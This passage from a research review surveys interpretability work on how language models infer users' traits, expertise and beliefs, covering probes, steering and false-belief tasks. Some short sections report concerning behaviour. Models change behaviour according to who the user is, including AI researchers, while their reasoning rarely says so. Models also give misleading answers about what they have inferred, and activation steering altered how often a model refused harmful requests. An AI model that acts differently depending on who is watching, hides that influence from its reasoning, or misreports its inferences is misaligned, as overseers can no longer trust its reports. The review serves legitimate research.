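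PRISM is a set of real conversations with people from 75 countries who reported their own traits. On this data, the smaller model's decoder identified users' gender 61% of the time, compared with 56% for asking the model directly. The decoder agreed with the model's revealed belief 73% of the time, more often than a linear probe trained on users' true gender did. So even in real conversations, the decoder recovered information about how the model would treat a person that the person's true gender didn't provide.

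However, revealed beliefs depend heavily on the follow-up question. When asked to write a story about the user, Llama almost always made the main character female, regardless of who the user was. The researchers found two prompts that worked for gender in the smaller model, but none that worked for the larger model or for other traits in PRISM.

To test whether they could control the model's replies, the researchers adjusted its activations in 20 small steps until the decoder gave a chosen answer, for example changing a user's country from Switzerland to Lebanon. They then put the edited activations back into the original model. One version of the decoder read from a single middle layer and another from every layer, and the two read about equally well. Edits made through the single-layer decoder switched that decoder's answer to the new country but barely changed the model's replies, while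 edits made through the all-layer decoder did change them.

This is the clearest case so far of a method that reads a trait from the model well but can't change it there. Later layers may look back at the user's words and work out the trait again, or the small steps may have found a change that affects the decoder but not the model. A further experiment favours the second explanation. The researchers found 14 neurons, the individual units inside the network, that made the smaller model treat a user as French. Amplifying them made its replies more French and shifted both decoders' readings the same way, although neither decoder had been trained on such changes. So the single-layer decoder does detect changes that affect the model's behaviour when the model's own neurons produce them. In a follow-up, *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) trained a decoder to predict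 the model's behaviour.

### Squeezing the user into 128 numbers

*User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* trains reading and writing together. After a conversation, the researchers ask the model multiple-choice questions about 13 of its user's traits, such as income, education and emotional state. They shuffle the options and average the probability the model gives to each answer. Then they ask the same questions of a second copy of the model that hasn't seen the conversation.

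The only link between the copies is a short list of numbers. A matrix $A$ compresses the first copy's activations $h$ at one layer, which are 4,096 numbers, into a user vector $v = Ah$ of 128. A matrix $B$ turns $v$ back into a full-length list and adds it to the second copy's activations. Training leaves both copies unchanged and adjusts only $A$ and $B$, so as to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{c,a}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(b_a(c)\,\|\,\hat b_a(c)\big)\Big]$$

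Here $b_a(c)$ is the first copy's set of probabilities for trait $a$ after conversation $c$, and $\hat b_a(c)$ is the second copy's. The divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero when the two agree and grows as they differ more. If the first copy puts 80% on "university" and 20% on "school" while the second is evenly split, the divergence is about 0.28 bits. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over conversations and traits. The second copy can score well only if the 128 numbers contain the information the first copy's answers depended on.

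The researchers steer a model by subtracting the average user vector for one value of a trait from the average for another and adding the difference through $B$. This flipped 78% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers about the trait, compared with 21% for steering on the raw activations and 13% for random vectors of the same size. The advantage was smaller in Qwen3 (51% against 38%) and OLMo 3 (44% against 21%).

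The comparison is a little unfair to raw steering, because $B$ was trained to change answers to these multiple-choice questions, and success is also measured by flipped answers to such questions. For ordinary requests, the evidence is a handful of examples, such as a film recommendation that changed with the user's inferred traits. Steering one trait also flipped the answers about the other twelve 37% of the time. Some spillover is reasonable, since a higher income makes a university education more likely, but Harding's procedure requires other properties to stay nearly fixed. Changing the intent that a model attributes to its user also changed how often it refused harmful requests.

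In this study, probes trained on traits stated in the prompt, like several of those above, transferred badly to natural conversations. They scored 0.99 out of 1 on similar prompts but only 0.43 on natural conversations, where they had to predict the model's own answers about its user and guessing would score about 0.34. Probes trained on natural conversations scored 0.70 there and 0.72 on the stated traits. A stated trait may therefore produce a different internal state in the model than one inferred over a conversation. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) compared six common ways of conveying the same persona to seven models, and similarly found that the choice can change a study's conclusions about bias.

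### Real conversations

If models adapt to the kind of person they are talking to, their advice should differ between groups of real users. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three open models with up to 27 billion parameters. The researchers added questions about salaries, benefits, medicine, law and politics to the end of real conversations, including those in PRISM. For example, a conversation about travel would end with a question about what starting salary to request.

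Many differences between groups were statistically significant but tiny. Where recommended salaries differed significantly, the gap between the most distant groups averaged $342 and never exceeded $883. Recommendations could differ by as much as $20,000 between individual conversations. The topic of the conversation predicted the advice far better than the user's traits did, often in ways that made little sense. In one model, salary advice depended more on whether the user had been talking about job hunting or travel than on age or gender.

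Linear probes predicted users' true traits only slightly better than guessing. Belief Self-Distillation got much better results, but its probes predicted what the model believed about the user, which could be wrong, so the findings don't conflict. Together, the studies suggest that small open models form a rough and often mistaken picture of their users. They also suggest that this picture can affect the answer when researchers manipulate it, but that in everyday use the subject of the conversation usually matters more.

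### How quickly the picture changes

A chat model quickly makes inferences about its user, and any new message can change them. A name or job title in one message is enough to change the readings of Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's probes, and the dashboard's predictions improved as conversations continued.

Some models retain these inferences better than others. Neplenbroek and colleagues tested conversations in which users stated their age and then discussed neutral topics for six rounds. The probe on Llama still identified the age correctly more than 90% of the time, while accuracy for OLMo 2 fell to 67%. In a similar test, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found little decay over five or more turns.

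Whether the inferred user changes in proportion to the evidence matters more than how quickly it changes. If the chemistry teacher says her statistician friend is taking over the keyboard, the inferred user should change at once. If she mentions that she enjoys sewing, it should hardly change. The stereotype experiments show that models of this size can change it too much in response to a cue like sewing. Models may also combine cues in ways that are hard to predict. When Yan and colleagues put cues to two traits into one conversation, the activations shifted by roughly the sum of the shifts for each trait alone, but the recommendations shifted 28% to 38% less than the corresponding sum.

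### What models infer and what they say

When asked what they have inferred about a user, models often give misleading answers. In the conversations full of stereotypes, the probes showed large shifts, but when users asked "What is my race?" or "What is my gender?", the models named the stereotyped group at most 2% of the time. On PRISM, the decoder for the 70-billion-parameter Llama identified users' gender 47% of the time, while the model itself did so 26% of the time when asked an open question and 6% when given multiple-choice options. The smaller Llama answered such questions much better, so direct questioning may become less reliable as models improve.

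Training is one likely reason, since developers teach models not to guess at race or gender. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that GPT-5 declined over 98% of requests for career advice that began "as a man" or "as a woman", and asked for more context instead. But when its stored notes on the user mentioned a sport, it chose the stereotypically male occupation in 83% of cases for sports associated with men and 63% for sports associated with women. GPT-5's activations aren't public, so we can't tell whether it inferred a gender or linked the sports to the jobs directly.

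A user's identity can affect a model's behavior without appearing in its written reasoning. In *User awareness in frontier models* (2026), Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave models the identities of 280 real and invented users during tasks unrelated to who the user was. They did this mostly through Claude Code, a coding agent that shows the model its user's e-mail address. When the user was a well-known AI researcher, Claude was on average 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had said. For Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, the drop was 5 points. Claude's reasoning mentioned the user in under 1% of about 14,000 trials.

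Across 24 models from six families, the effects of her name persisted while mentions of it became rarer. Claude Opus 4.5 referred to the user's identity in 30% of its reasoning, and the newest Claude and GPT models did so in under 3%, although Gemini 3.5 Flash still did in 63%. These models are much stronger than those whose activations researchers can examine, and their behavior suggests that inferences about users affect strong models too. But this behavior is only weak evidence of how they represent a user, because a famous name could act as a cue like any other.

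### Traits as proxies for knowledge

As representations of traits, these states do fairly well on the first four tests. Probes and decoders can read them in new conversations, though less well in natural ones. Altering them changes the model's replies, though seldom without side effects. They can be wrong in ways that explain a bad answer, as in the dress example. Names, jobs, food and slang all affect them, and the model's answers about films, careers, prices and flights all depend on them, which is roughly the arrangement Whiten described.

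But the first test concerns what a person knows, and none of these experiments measured that. Education is the trait most closely related to knowledge, but it is a weak guide even when it is accurate. Suppose half of all users went to university, and 30% of that half know the term "null hypothesis", compared with 5% of the other half. The uncertainty about whether a given user knows the term is then 0.67 bits. Learning whether the user went to university removes 0.09 bits on average, or about an eighth.

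The models' estimates of education are far from exact. In the Belief Self-Distillation study, Llama placed 94% of users in the "university" category. Neplenbroek and colleagues had Kimi K2.6, a strong open model, guess the education of PRISM users with extended reasoning switched off. It scored 33.0 out of 100, while guessing at random would score 33.3 and always naming the most common level would score 59.7.

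Representations of these traits can't pass the fifth or sixth test. A user's age isn't a claim that she and the model might disagree about, as they might about what 0.03 means, and recording her education as "university" doesn't show whether she knows "standard deviation" but not "null hypothesis". Choi and colleagues' definition of user attributes includes knowledge of a particular fact, but they evaluated their decoders on gender, country, occupation, religion and similar attributes. Some models also seem to keep a rating of the user's expertise in a field, which is closer to what they need to adjust an explanation. The chemistry teacher and the statistics teacher next door could share an age, a gender, a level of education and a salary. A model that represented nothing else about them would have no reason to explain the p-value to only one of them.

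## How models register a user's level of expertise

If a model keeps a rating of the chemistry teacher's expertise in statistics, it should explain more to her when the rating is low. Researchers first looked for this effect in models' answers, and more recently for the rating itself in the activations.

### How far answers change

In *Know Your Audience*, Rooein, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023) asked four models 100 science questions and named an age, a school level or a difficulty to aim for. They scored the answers for reading ease, which falls as words and sentences get longer. A score above 90 suits 11-year-olds, and one below 30 suits college graduates. ChatGPT's answers averaged 17.3 when the prompt asked for an 11-year-old's version and 17.5 when it asked for a 22-year-old's. Across the four models, about 15% of answers fell in the recommended range. A classifier could reliably tell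 answers written for children from those written for adults, so the answers did differ in ways that reading ease misses. It couldn't tell the narrower age groups or school levels apart.

Two years later the results were still weak. In *ELI-Why*, Joshi, He and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 answer 400 "why" questions for readers with an elementary, high-school or graduate education. Raters who didn't know the intended reader identified the right level for only 50% of the explanations, and they judged most of them suitable for high school. They identified the right level for 79% of the explanations that the researchers had picked from the web by hand, though these covered only 40 questions.

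*Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose* (2026) tests a newer model, GPT-5.1, on giving answers at several levels at once. One measure of complexity moved in the right direction in only 32% of GPT-5.1's responses when the levels ran from college student to senior researcher, and in 51% when they ran from child to expert. Models separated the two lowest levels better than the higher ones. *Assessing the Pedagogical Readiness of Large Language Models as AI Tutors* (2026), which covers school subjects in Nepal, found a similar weakness in teaching. Kimi K2 solved 95% of the problems but explained only 78% of them clearly enough for the pupils' grade.

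In ordinary conversations nobody names an audience, so the model has to infer the user's level. *Speaking the Right Language* (Palta, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2025) studied 25,033 conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot. GPT-4 Turbo rated each user's expertise from the user's messages, and separately rated the expertise that Copilot's replies seemed to assume. The replies assumed too much in 57.4% of conversations and too little in 4.2%. The telephone callers in Horton and Gerrig's study also mostly assumed too much when they misjudged each other's general knowledge. Users may encourage models to assume too much, since satisfaction was higher with expert-level replies whatever the user's level, and fell when a reply underestimated the user. These are correlations between one model's ratings of another's conversations, so they don't show that assuming too much expertise makes people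 happier.

Wording can also change the level of a reply when the user's knowledge stays the same. *It's How You Ask* (2026) compared requests phrased in ways associated with women or with men, asking for emails, job applications and resignation letters. Phrasing associated with women led to plainer and less formal text, most clearly in emails and job applications. The surface-cue account predicts this, although it is reasonable for a model to match the user's register when writing a letter for them.

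None of these studies can show why a model adapts badly. It might misjudge the user's expertise, or judge it correctly but fail to write at that level. In 2023, ChatGPT's answers barely changed even when the prompt stated the reader's age, so misjudging the reader can't fully explain that case. Telling the two failures apart requires measuring the model's estimate of the user independently of its reply.

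### The expertise direction

Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, built such a measurement for three open models: Gemma 2 with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, and Llama 3 with 8 billion. They wrote a set of sentences that an expert might say, such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years", and a set for novices, such as "I'm just starting to learn about this topic". No sentence mentioned a profession. They averaged the activations for each set at a middle layer and subtracted one average from the other:

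$$e = \bar h_{\text{expert}} - \bar h_{\text{novice}}$$

The vector $e$ is the expertise direction. To score a new message, they took the activations $h$ at its last token and measured how far they extend along that direction:

$$E = h \cdot \frac{e}{\lVert e \rVert}$$

If activations had only two numbers, with $e = (3, 4)$ and $h = (2, 1)$, the score would be $(2 \times 3 + 1 \times 4)/5 = 2$. A higher score should mean that the model rates the user as more expert.

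For test questions, they chose 20 common occupations and had GPT-5 write 100 questions for each, a quarter of them for someone new to the job and the rest for people with 2, 10 or 20 years' experience. They sampled five replies to every question and measured the reading level of each reply $Y$ as the average of two standard formulas:

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\text{FKGL}(Y) + \text{DCRS}(Y)\big)$$

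$$\text{FKGL} = 0.39\,w + 11.8\,s - 15.59$$

$$\text{DCRS} = 0.1579\,a + 0.0496\,w$$

Here $w$ is the average number of words per sentence, $s$ is the average number of syllables per word, and $a$ is the percentage of words that are not on a list of words fourth-graders know. The first formula is the Flesch–Kincaid grade level, which estimates the US school grade a reader needs, and the second is the Dale–Chall score. On 64 articles that other researchers had rewritten for three levels of English learner, the combined measure rose from 8.8 to 10.0 to 10.7, so it tracks difficulty.

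The Flesch–Kincaid grade doesn't measure whether a reply explains its terms. "The data let us reject the null hypothesis" has a grade of about 6.7. Adding "which is the assumption that the two catalysts are equally good" explains the term but raises the grade to about 10.5, because the sentence is longer. A model that explained more to beginners could therefore score as if it were writing for experts. Fuentes and Mueller also cut replies off at 100 tokens, so they measured only the opening lines.

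Adding the expertise direction to the activations raised the reading level of replies, and subtracting it lowered the level. The size of the change varied by occupation. The score also depended on what users said about themselves. When a question ended with "For reference, I am a" and a profession, the score was higher for the relevant profession than for unrelated ones in nearly all 20 occupations. Adults scored higher than children in every model, and college graduates scored higher than people who had never attended college in all but the smaller Gemma.

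Details irrelevant to competence also changed the score. The smaller Gemma scored users who called themselves White or Black higher than those who called themselves Hispanic or Asian, while the larger one gave high scores to low-income, Hispanic and Black users. The reading level of the replies changed with income but hardly changed with race or gender, so a reviewer who read only the replies would have missed most of these shifts. Because the two Gemma models scored different groups higher, the shifts may reflect accidents of wording more than consistent estimates of who is competent.

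Fuentes and Mueller also examined the models' base versions, which have not had the instruction tuning that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Groups mostly ranked in the same order before and after tuning. Tuning significantly widened the gaps in reading level between replies to adults and children, and between replies to graduates and non-graduates. Predicting text therefore seems to be enough to produce something like a rating, and tuning seems to connect it more strongly to the reply.

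### From reading level to hiring

If the direction stands for competence in general, it should affect other decisions as well. Fuentes and Mueller gave the models 111 résumés for an IT job, each in versions with different names to signal race and gender, and asked for a yes or no on hiring. Steering at the last token changed the share of candidates that the models accepted:

| Model | Towards expertise | No steering | Away from expertise |
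|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 74.6% | 49.6% | 24.8% |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 78.4% | 78.4% | 52.7% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 98.9% | 95.3% | 41.2% |

One direction that affects both reading level and hiring partly meets the fourth test, which requires many causes and many effects. The direction need not affect everything, and in experiments from 2025, claiming expertise did not change sycophancy (see the section on sycophancy).

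The candidate in this task isn't the user, so the direction can't represent only what the user knows. The scores poorly predict the models' own decisions. In the smaller Gemma, accepted candidates scored 35.07 on average and rejected candidates scored 34.84. In Llama, rejected candidates often scored higher than accepted ones. Neither the hiring rates nor the scores differed significantly by race or gender, so the demographic shifts in the first task didn't carry over to this one.

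### What the direction stands for

The expertise direction could be an estimate of what the user knows, a style setting that makes text more or less technical, or a signal that the question fits the user's stated job.

A vector computed as the difference between the averages for expert and novice sentences includes whatever differs on average between them, such as confidence, talk of past years and a more formal tone. Nothing in the method favours expertise over these other differences. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* points out that a difference of averages depends only on the centres of the two groups, whereas a probe is trained to separate individual examples.

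The scores for adults and graduates and the effect of a relevant profession are consistent with an estimate of the user's knowledge. But a child is also unlikely to ask how to resolve a merge conflict in a shared codebase, so a signal of how well the person matches the question could produce much the same scores. A vector that Fuentes and Mueller built for the hiring task is evidence against this second explanation. They built it by comparing résumés that suited a job with résumés that didn't, and it was much less similar to the expertise direction than most of their other vectors were. However, it may come from a different layer and position, which would lower the similarity whatever the two vectors represent.

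The steering results favour a style setting. In one published example, a developer asks the smaller Gemma how to read someone else's code. Steered towards expertise, the model gives beginner's advice in an expert's vocabulary, telling the developer to start with the basics and make sure of "data structures, algorithms, control flow". The shifts with race that left the reading level unchanged are harder to explain this way, because a style setting should affect the style, but they may have been too small to do so.

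The direction may represent being good at one's job more broadly. The vectors for adaptability, collaboration, leadership and several other qualities pointed in nearly the same direction as the one for expertise. Experience was an exception, although it is closer in meaning to expertise than adaptability is. In Llama, steering towards either collaboration or adaptability raised the hiring rate to 100%. But steering away from expertise lowered the rate much more than steering away from either of those two, so the vectors aren't interchangeable.

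A researcher would have to vary knowledge, style and job separately to decide between these readings. Suppose three people ask about titration, a standard laboratory method in chemistry. The table shows whether each person's expertise score should be high or low under each reading.

| The user says | Estimate of knowledge | Style setting | Fit between job and question |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I teach chemistry, but I moved over from history last week and have never studied it" | Low | Low | High |
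| "I drive a bus, but I ran a titration lab for twenty years" | High | High | Low |
| "I've taught chemistry for twenty years and need wording for 11-year-olds" | High | Low | High |

The steering experiment also needs two controls, neither of which Fuentes and Mueller describe. The first is steering with random vectors of the same size, to measure how much any disturbance changes the reading level. This matters because random vectors flipped 13% of the answers in the Belief Self-Distillation study. The second is a vector made from requests for technical and plain writing. If the researcher removed that component from the expertise direction and the remainder still changed which terms a reply defined, style alone couldn't explain the effect.

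### Steering with style and knowledge together

Fichtel, Prange and Wachsmuth (2026), in *Attribute-Based Activation Steering of LLMs for Group-Specific Explanation Generation*, came close to separating style from knowledge. They wanted explanations suited to a particular profession, such as an explanation of DNA for game developers. They took answers from eleven Stack Exchange forums, assuming, for example, that people who answer on the game development forum are game developers. They then had a language model list features of each author's style and knowledge, and kept the five most characteristic features of each kind for every group.

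They then rewrote the style features as instructions to the model ("You include code snippets") and the knowledge features as statements by the user ("I understand game development"). For each sentence, they subtracted the activations for its negation from the activations for the sentence. This gave them ten vectors per group, five about how to write and five about what the reader knows. They steered with the sum of each group's vectors, giving more weight to the more typical features. They report no test of steering with the style and knowledge vectors separately, which would have shown whether a statement about the reader's knowledge does anything that a style instruction doesn't.

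They compared this method with prompting and with ordinary steering, which uses the average activations for one group's answers minus the average for the other groups'. A classifier estimated how likely each explanation was to come from the target group (specificity), and another program checked what share of its claims Wikipedia supports (factuality). For the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, with only the group named in the prompt, the results were:

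| Method | Specificity | Factuality |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 0.128 | 0.322 |
| Ordinary steering | 0.694 | 0.126 |
| Steering by attributes | 0.386 | 0.264 |

The explanations that best fitted the group contained the fewest supported claims. Steering by attributes gave the best balance between fit and supported claims for Qwen. For Llama 3.1, a prompt that listed the same ten features did slightly better than any kind of steering, and for Ministral, ordinary steering did best.

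Three biologists, three game developers and three philosophers then rated Qwen's explanations of 50 questions on a scale from 1 to 5. They gave steering by attributes 4.17 for how well the explanations fitted their profession, compared with 3.46 for ordinary steering and 3.12 for prompting. Prompting scored highest for helpfulness, with 4.03 compared with 3.64 for steering by attributes. The experts often disagreed with one another. The comparison also gave steering by attributes an advantage on fit, because only its prompt listed the group's features.

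The DNA example suggests why a better fit didn't help. Ordinary steering produced a piece of program code. Steering by attributes produced an answer that compared DNA to the code that defines a game, then recommended commenting complex code. The prompted answer explained what nucleotides and base pairs are. This is the more useful adaptation, because a game developer probably doesn't know what a nucleotide is. Both kinds of steering mostly moved the answer towards the reader's own subject, which has little to do with what she doesn't know about DNA.

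### What the cues are worth

A model can estimate a user's expertise only as well as the cues allow, and cues that work on one set of texts may fail on another. In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026) trained probes to predict language learners' proficiency from their essays. They used nine collections of essays in seven languages, and seven embedding models, which turn a text into numbers for search and comparison. Agreement with the official grades, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, averaged 0.587 on held-out essays from the same collections but 0.379 on collections not used in training. A program that used only essay length, sentence length and word length scored 0.446 and 0.336, so the probes' advantage shrank from 0.141 to 0.043.

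Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan suspect that the probes learned which topics and languages went with which grades, since exam boards set different tasks at different levels. The study concerns command of a language, and the models weren't chat models, so it isn't direct evidence about expertise in statistics. Probes for statistical expertise face the same problem, however, because beginners and specialists ask about different things. The expertise direction did transfer from general self-descriptions to stated jobs, which is encouraging, but Fuentes and Mueller tested it on a few fixed templates, not on real conversations.

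*ExPerT* tests how well a model can infer a user's expertise from a single query. Forty students of chemistry, computer science and business typed 1,270 queries in all three fields and rated their own expertise on each from 1 (novice) to 5 (expert). GPT-4.1 then predicted the ratings with an average error of 0.49 levels from the text, 0.79 from the typing rhythm and 0.40 from both. Four earlier methods, which rely on user profiles or past dialogue, were off by 1.16 to 1.35. Just over half of the queries were labeled "novice", and a program that always gave that answer would have been off by about 0.95, a smaller error than any of the four methods had.

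The good results depended on ten earlier queries from the same student, with the student's own ratings, and got worse when the examples came from other people. Ten rated queries can show that a student knows chemistry but not business, which a single question seldom does. One student who rated himself an expert asked the chatbot to "tell me everything that you know" about two methods of scheduling computer tasks. GPT-4.1 rated him a novice from the text alone but an expert when it also had the typing data, because he had typed the technical terms quickly and without corrections. Ordinary chat models receive only the finished text.

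Even a correct rating helps some users much more than others. In a follow-up, 16 of the students compared replies written with and without their own rating in the prompt. Average satisfaction rose from 3.60 to 4.08 out of 5 for queries they had asked as novices and from 3.52 to 4.28 for those they had asked as experts, but only from 3.66 to 3.67 for queries at the intermediate level. Intermediate users probably have the most uneven knowledge, so a single rating describes them least well.

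When the text doesn't reveal a user's level of expertise, a model can ask. Cao and Huang (2026), in *Clarify User Expertise*, had GPT-4o judge the asker's level five times for each question in two sets of exam questions. On one set, its judgements agreed only moderately (0.41 on a scale where 1 is perfect). On the other, it answered "unknown" 83% of the time, which is sensible, since anyone can paste in a question full of jargon. Cao and Huang then built PASSING, a system that questions users before answering and learned what to ask by practising on simulated users. They gave each simulated user a map of the knowledge needed for a question and hid parts of it, more for a novice than for an expert. With an average of 1.2 questions per user, PASSING nearly tripled the accuracy of its estimates. It identifies particular gaps in the user's knowledge, then uses them to sort the user into one of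 five levels.

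## How models track what a particular person knows or believes

To represent which terms the chemistry teacher knows, or that she misreads the 0.03, a model has to link a particular person to a particular item and keep what she knows or believes separate from what is true. A rating of her expertise doesn't include this information. Researchers have mostly studied this ability with characters in short stories, where the text makes clear who saw what.

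### False-belief tasks

The classic test of whether someone can track another person's beliefs comes from developmental psychology. A child watches someone put an object in one place and leave. Somebody else moves the object, and the child has to say where the first person will look for it. A child who answers from her own knowledge names the new place and is wrong. As *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) recounts, Michal Kosinski gave tasks of this kind to language models. To rule out memorised answers, an assistant who didn't know the study's hypothesis wrote 40 new tasks, and GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-olds do.

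Tomer Ullman showed in 2023 that passing a false-belief test might mean little. In one standard story, a person finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and so believes that it contains chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, so the person could see the popcorn and would no longer hold the false belief. In many such cases, the older model GPT-3.5 passed the original task but missed the effect of the change. It seemed to be completing a familiar kind of story. *Understanding Large Language Models* raises a milder reading, that GPT-3.5 may have failed on transparency and not on belief, because models learn only from text and have never seen a transparent bag.

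Later work supports part of the criticism. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B scored only slightly above chance on stories from ExploreToM, a program that searches for belief-tracking stories that are hard for models. But *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (2026) traces most failures on such benchmarks to losing track of events in the story. Once models had a reliable record of those events, the remaining gap in reasoning about beliefs was much smaller than earlier results had suggested. So passing the standard task proves little, as Ullman argued, but failing a harder version doesn't prove that a model can't reason about beliefs. Ullman's transparent bag is still a very good control because it changes what the person knows while keeping nearly all the wording the same.

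### Probes for a character's belief

In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) looked for a character's beliefs in the activations of Mistral 7B, a small open model. In one of their stories, Noor, a barista, fills a pitcher with oat milk. A coworker swaps it for almond milk, and Noor either sees the swap or doesn't. They followed each story with a statement, such as "The milk pitcher contains oat milk", and labelled it twice, once for whether it is true and once for whether Noor would think so. They then trained linear probes to predict these labels from the activations of each attention head, one of the parallel units that make up an attention layer.

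Many heads carried information about whether the statement was true. Probes on most heads predicted Noor's view of it no better than chance, but probes on a group in the middle layers exceeded 80% accuracy. A single surface cue can't easily explain that result. Noor accepts "oat milk" only if she missed the swap and "almond milk" only if she saw it, so neither the word "see" nor the milk named in the statement predicts by itself whether she accepts the statement. A linear probe can succeed only if the head's activations already combine the two cues.

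The steering results were mixed. Pushing the activations towards "Noor accepts this statement" did nothing. Pushing them towards "Noor accepts this statement and it is false" raised Mistral's accuracy on false-belief stories from 33% to 66%, but lowered it on true-belief stories from 95% to 85%. The share of stories Mistral got right in both versions rose from 31% to 58%. In DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model, the same procedure raised false-belief accuracy from 47% to 74%, but the share of stories it got right in both versions rose only from 37% to 38%. Steering seems to have made the DeepSeek model more inclined to call any character mistaken, whether or not the character was.

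Later work found similar information in other models. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) repeated the probing on a model that takes video input and found many heads that carried the protagonist's belief. *Mechanist* (2026), which describes an AI system that researches the inner workings of models, identified "belief heads" in the small open model families Pythia and OLMo. During Pythia's training, its ability to handle stated beliefs changed along with the effect of masking those heads. Probes and masking cannot explain how a model arrives at a character's belief, which takes finer interventions.

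### Labels and lookups

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) traced the process step by step, mainly in Llama-3-70B, in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*. In their stories, two characters each fill a container. For example, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The model should answer "beer" when asked what Bob believes the bottle contains and "unknown" when asked what he believes the cup contains. Some stories add sentences about whether each character can observe the other. The model was right about 95% of the time without these sentences and 92% with them.

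According to Prakash and colleagues, the model first gives each character, container and drink an ordering label, marking it as the first or second of its kind. Bob is the first character, the bottle the first container and beer the first drink, and other names in the same positions would get the same labels. The model then puts one copy of a label beside a piece of information and another at the point where it may need that information later. Attention matches the copies and fetches the information, much as a cloakroom attendant uses a numbered ticket to find a coat. The researchers call this mechanism a lookback and found three of them.

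1. In the binding lookback, the activations at "beer" collect the labels "first character" and "first container" next to "first drink". When the question mentions Bob and the bottle, their labels travel to the end of the prompt. Attention matches them with the pair stored at "beer" and brings back the label "first drink".
2. In the answer lookback, attention uses the label "first drink" to find the drink itself and fetches "beer".
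3. In the visibility lookback, a sentence such as "Bob can observe Carla's actions" gets its own label. The question later uses that label to retrieve something about Carla, probably her ordering label, which gives Bob access to what she did.

The evidence comes from activation patching experiments, each using 80 pairs of stories whose questions the model answered correctly. The most informative experiment tests the answer lookback. Suppose the question is about Carla and the cup, so the answer is "coffee", the drink mentioned second. The researchers wrote another story that reversed the order of the characters and containers and used new drinks, so that the answer was "tea", the drink mentioned first. They then copied the activations at the last token of the prompt from the tea story into the run on the coffee story. Copying them after layer 56 made the model answer "tea" in all 80 cases.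 Copying them between layers 34 and 52 made it answer "beer", which is wrong for both stories. The copied activations evidently held the label "first drink", and in the coffee story the first drink is beer.

The other experiments follow the same logic, and together they locate each step in the network:

| Activations the researchers replaced | Layers where the answer changed as predicted | What they appear to hold |
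|---|---|---|
| Names of characters and containers, with the drinks held fixed | 20 to 34 | Labels for character and container |
| The two drinks | 33 to 38 | Labels for character, container and drink together |
| Last token of the prompt | 34 to 52 | Label of the correct drink |
| Last token of the prompt | After 56 | The drink itself |
| Sentence about who can observe whom | 10 to 23 | Visibility label |
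| Question and answer tokens | After 31 | What the observing character learns |

Between layers 24 and 31, replacing both the visibility sentence and the question had an effect, but replacing either one alone did not. This would be expected if the two hold matching copies of a label, since changing only one breaks the match.

The network therefore doesn't need to store anything like "Bob believes it is beer" before the question arrives. It keeps a record of who handled what and who could see whom, and works out the belief from that record when asked. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) likewise places the difference between belief and reality in how the model routes information, not in separate stores of beliefs and facts. A search for a user model might therefore miss it. A probe for "this user doesn't know the term" might find nothing at the end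 of the teacher's message, even in a model that could work out the answer as soon as it needed it. Editing one location could also fail, since the matching copy elsewhere would be unchanged.

### The lookbacks and the six tests

The lookbacks do best on the second and sixth tests, use and specificity. Patching changed the answers exactly as the proposed labels predicted, including the surprising answer "beer", and no other experiment in this report has shown use so precisely. The answer also depends on the specific character and container, so the model can represent that Bob knows about the bottle but not the cup, which a rating of how well informed Bob is could not capture.

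The first test is whether the information generalises to new people and wordings. The stories drew on 103 characters, 21 containers and 23 drinks. Llama-3.1-405B and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model showed the same steps. Preliminary experiments on the stories Zhu and colleagues used, such as the one about Noor, also found signs of labels and lookbacks. But those labels were in different parts of the activations, so a tool that reads them in one kind of text can't be expected to work in another. With three characters and three containers, none of the three models reliably solved the stories in which characters could observe one another.

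The evidence on error is limited because every experiment started from correct answers. The results therefore don't show whether a mistaken label explains the mistakes a model makes on its own. The fourth test requires many causes and many effects, but the set-up allows only two sources of knowledge, acting and observing, and one effect, the answer to a direct question.

It is harder to judge whether models separate a character's view from the facts. In the restaurant stories nobody refills a container, so characters can be ignorant but never hold false beliefs. Ignorance is the simpler case that Phillips and colleagues describe, and about as much as a minimal theory of mind would require. The evidence that models track false beliefs comes from the preliminary experiments. A sceptic can also object that models need the same kind of tracking to answer "what did Bob put in the bottle?", which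 is a question about events, not minds. The visibility step answers this objection best, because it changes what a character counts as knowing without changing anything the character did.

The prompt also helped the model by telling it to track each character's beliefs, explaining that a belief comes only from acting or observing, and telling it to use "unknown" for everything else. The teacher's questions contain no such instructions.

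### Stating a belief and acting on it

Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) tested in *SimpleToM* whether models use what they can state about a person's knowledge. They had language models write two-sentence stories and kept the 1,147 that all three human checkers approved. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary picks it up in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. Models are asked whether Mary is likely to know about the mould, whether she will pay for the can or report the mould, and, once she has paid, whether that was reasonable. Random guessing would be right half the time.

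| Model | Awareness | Behaviour | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
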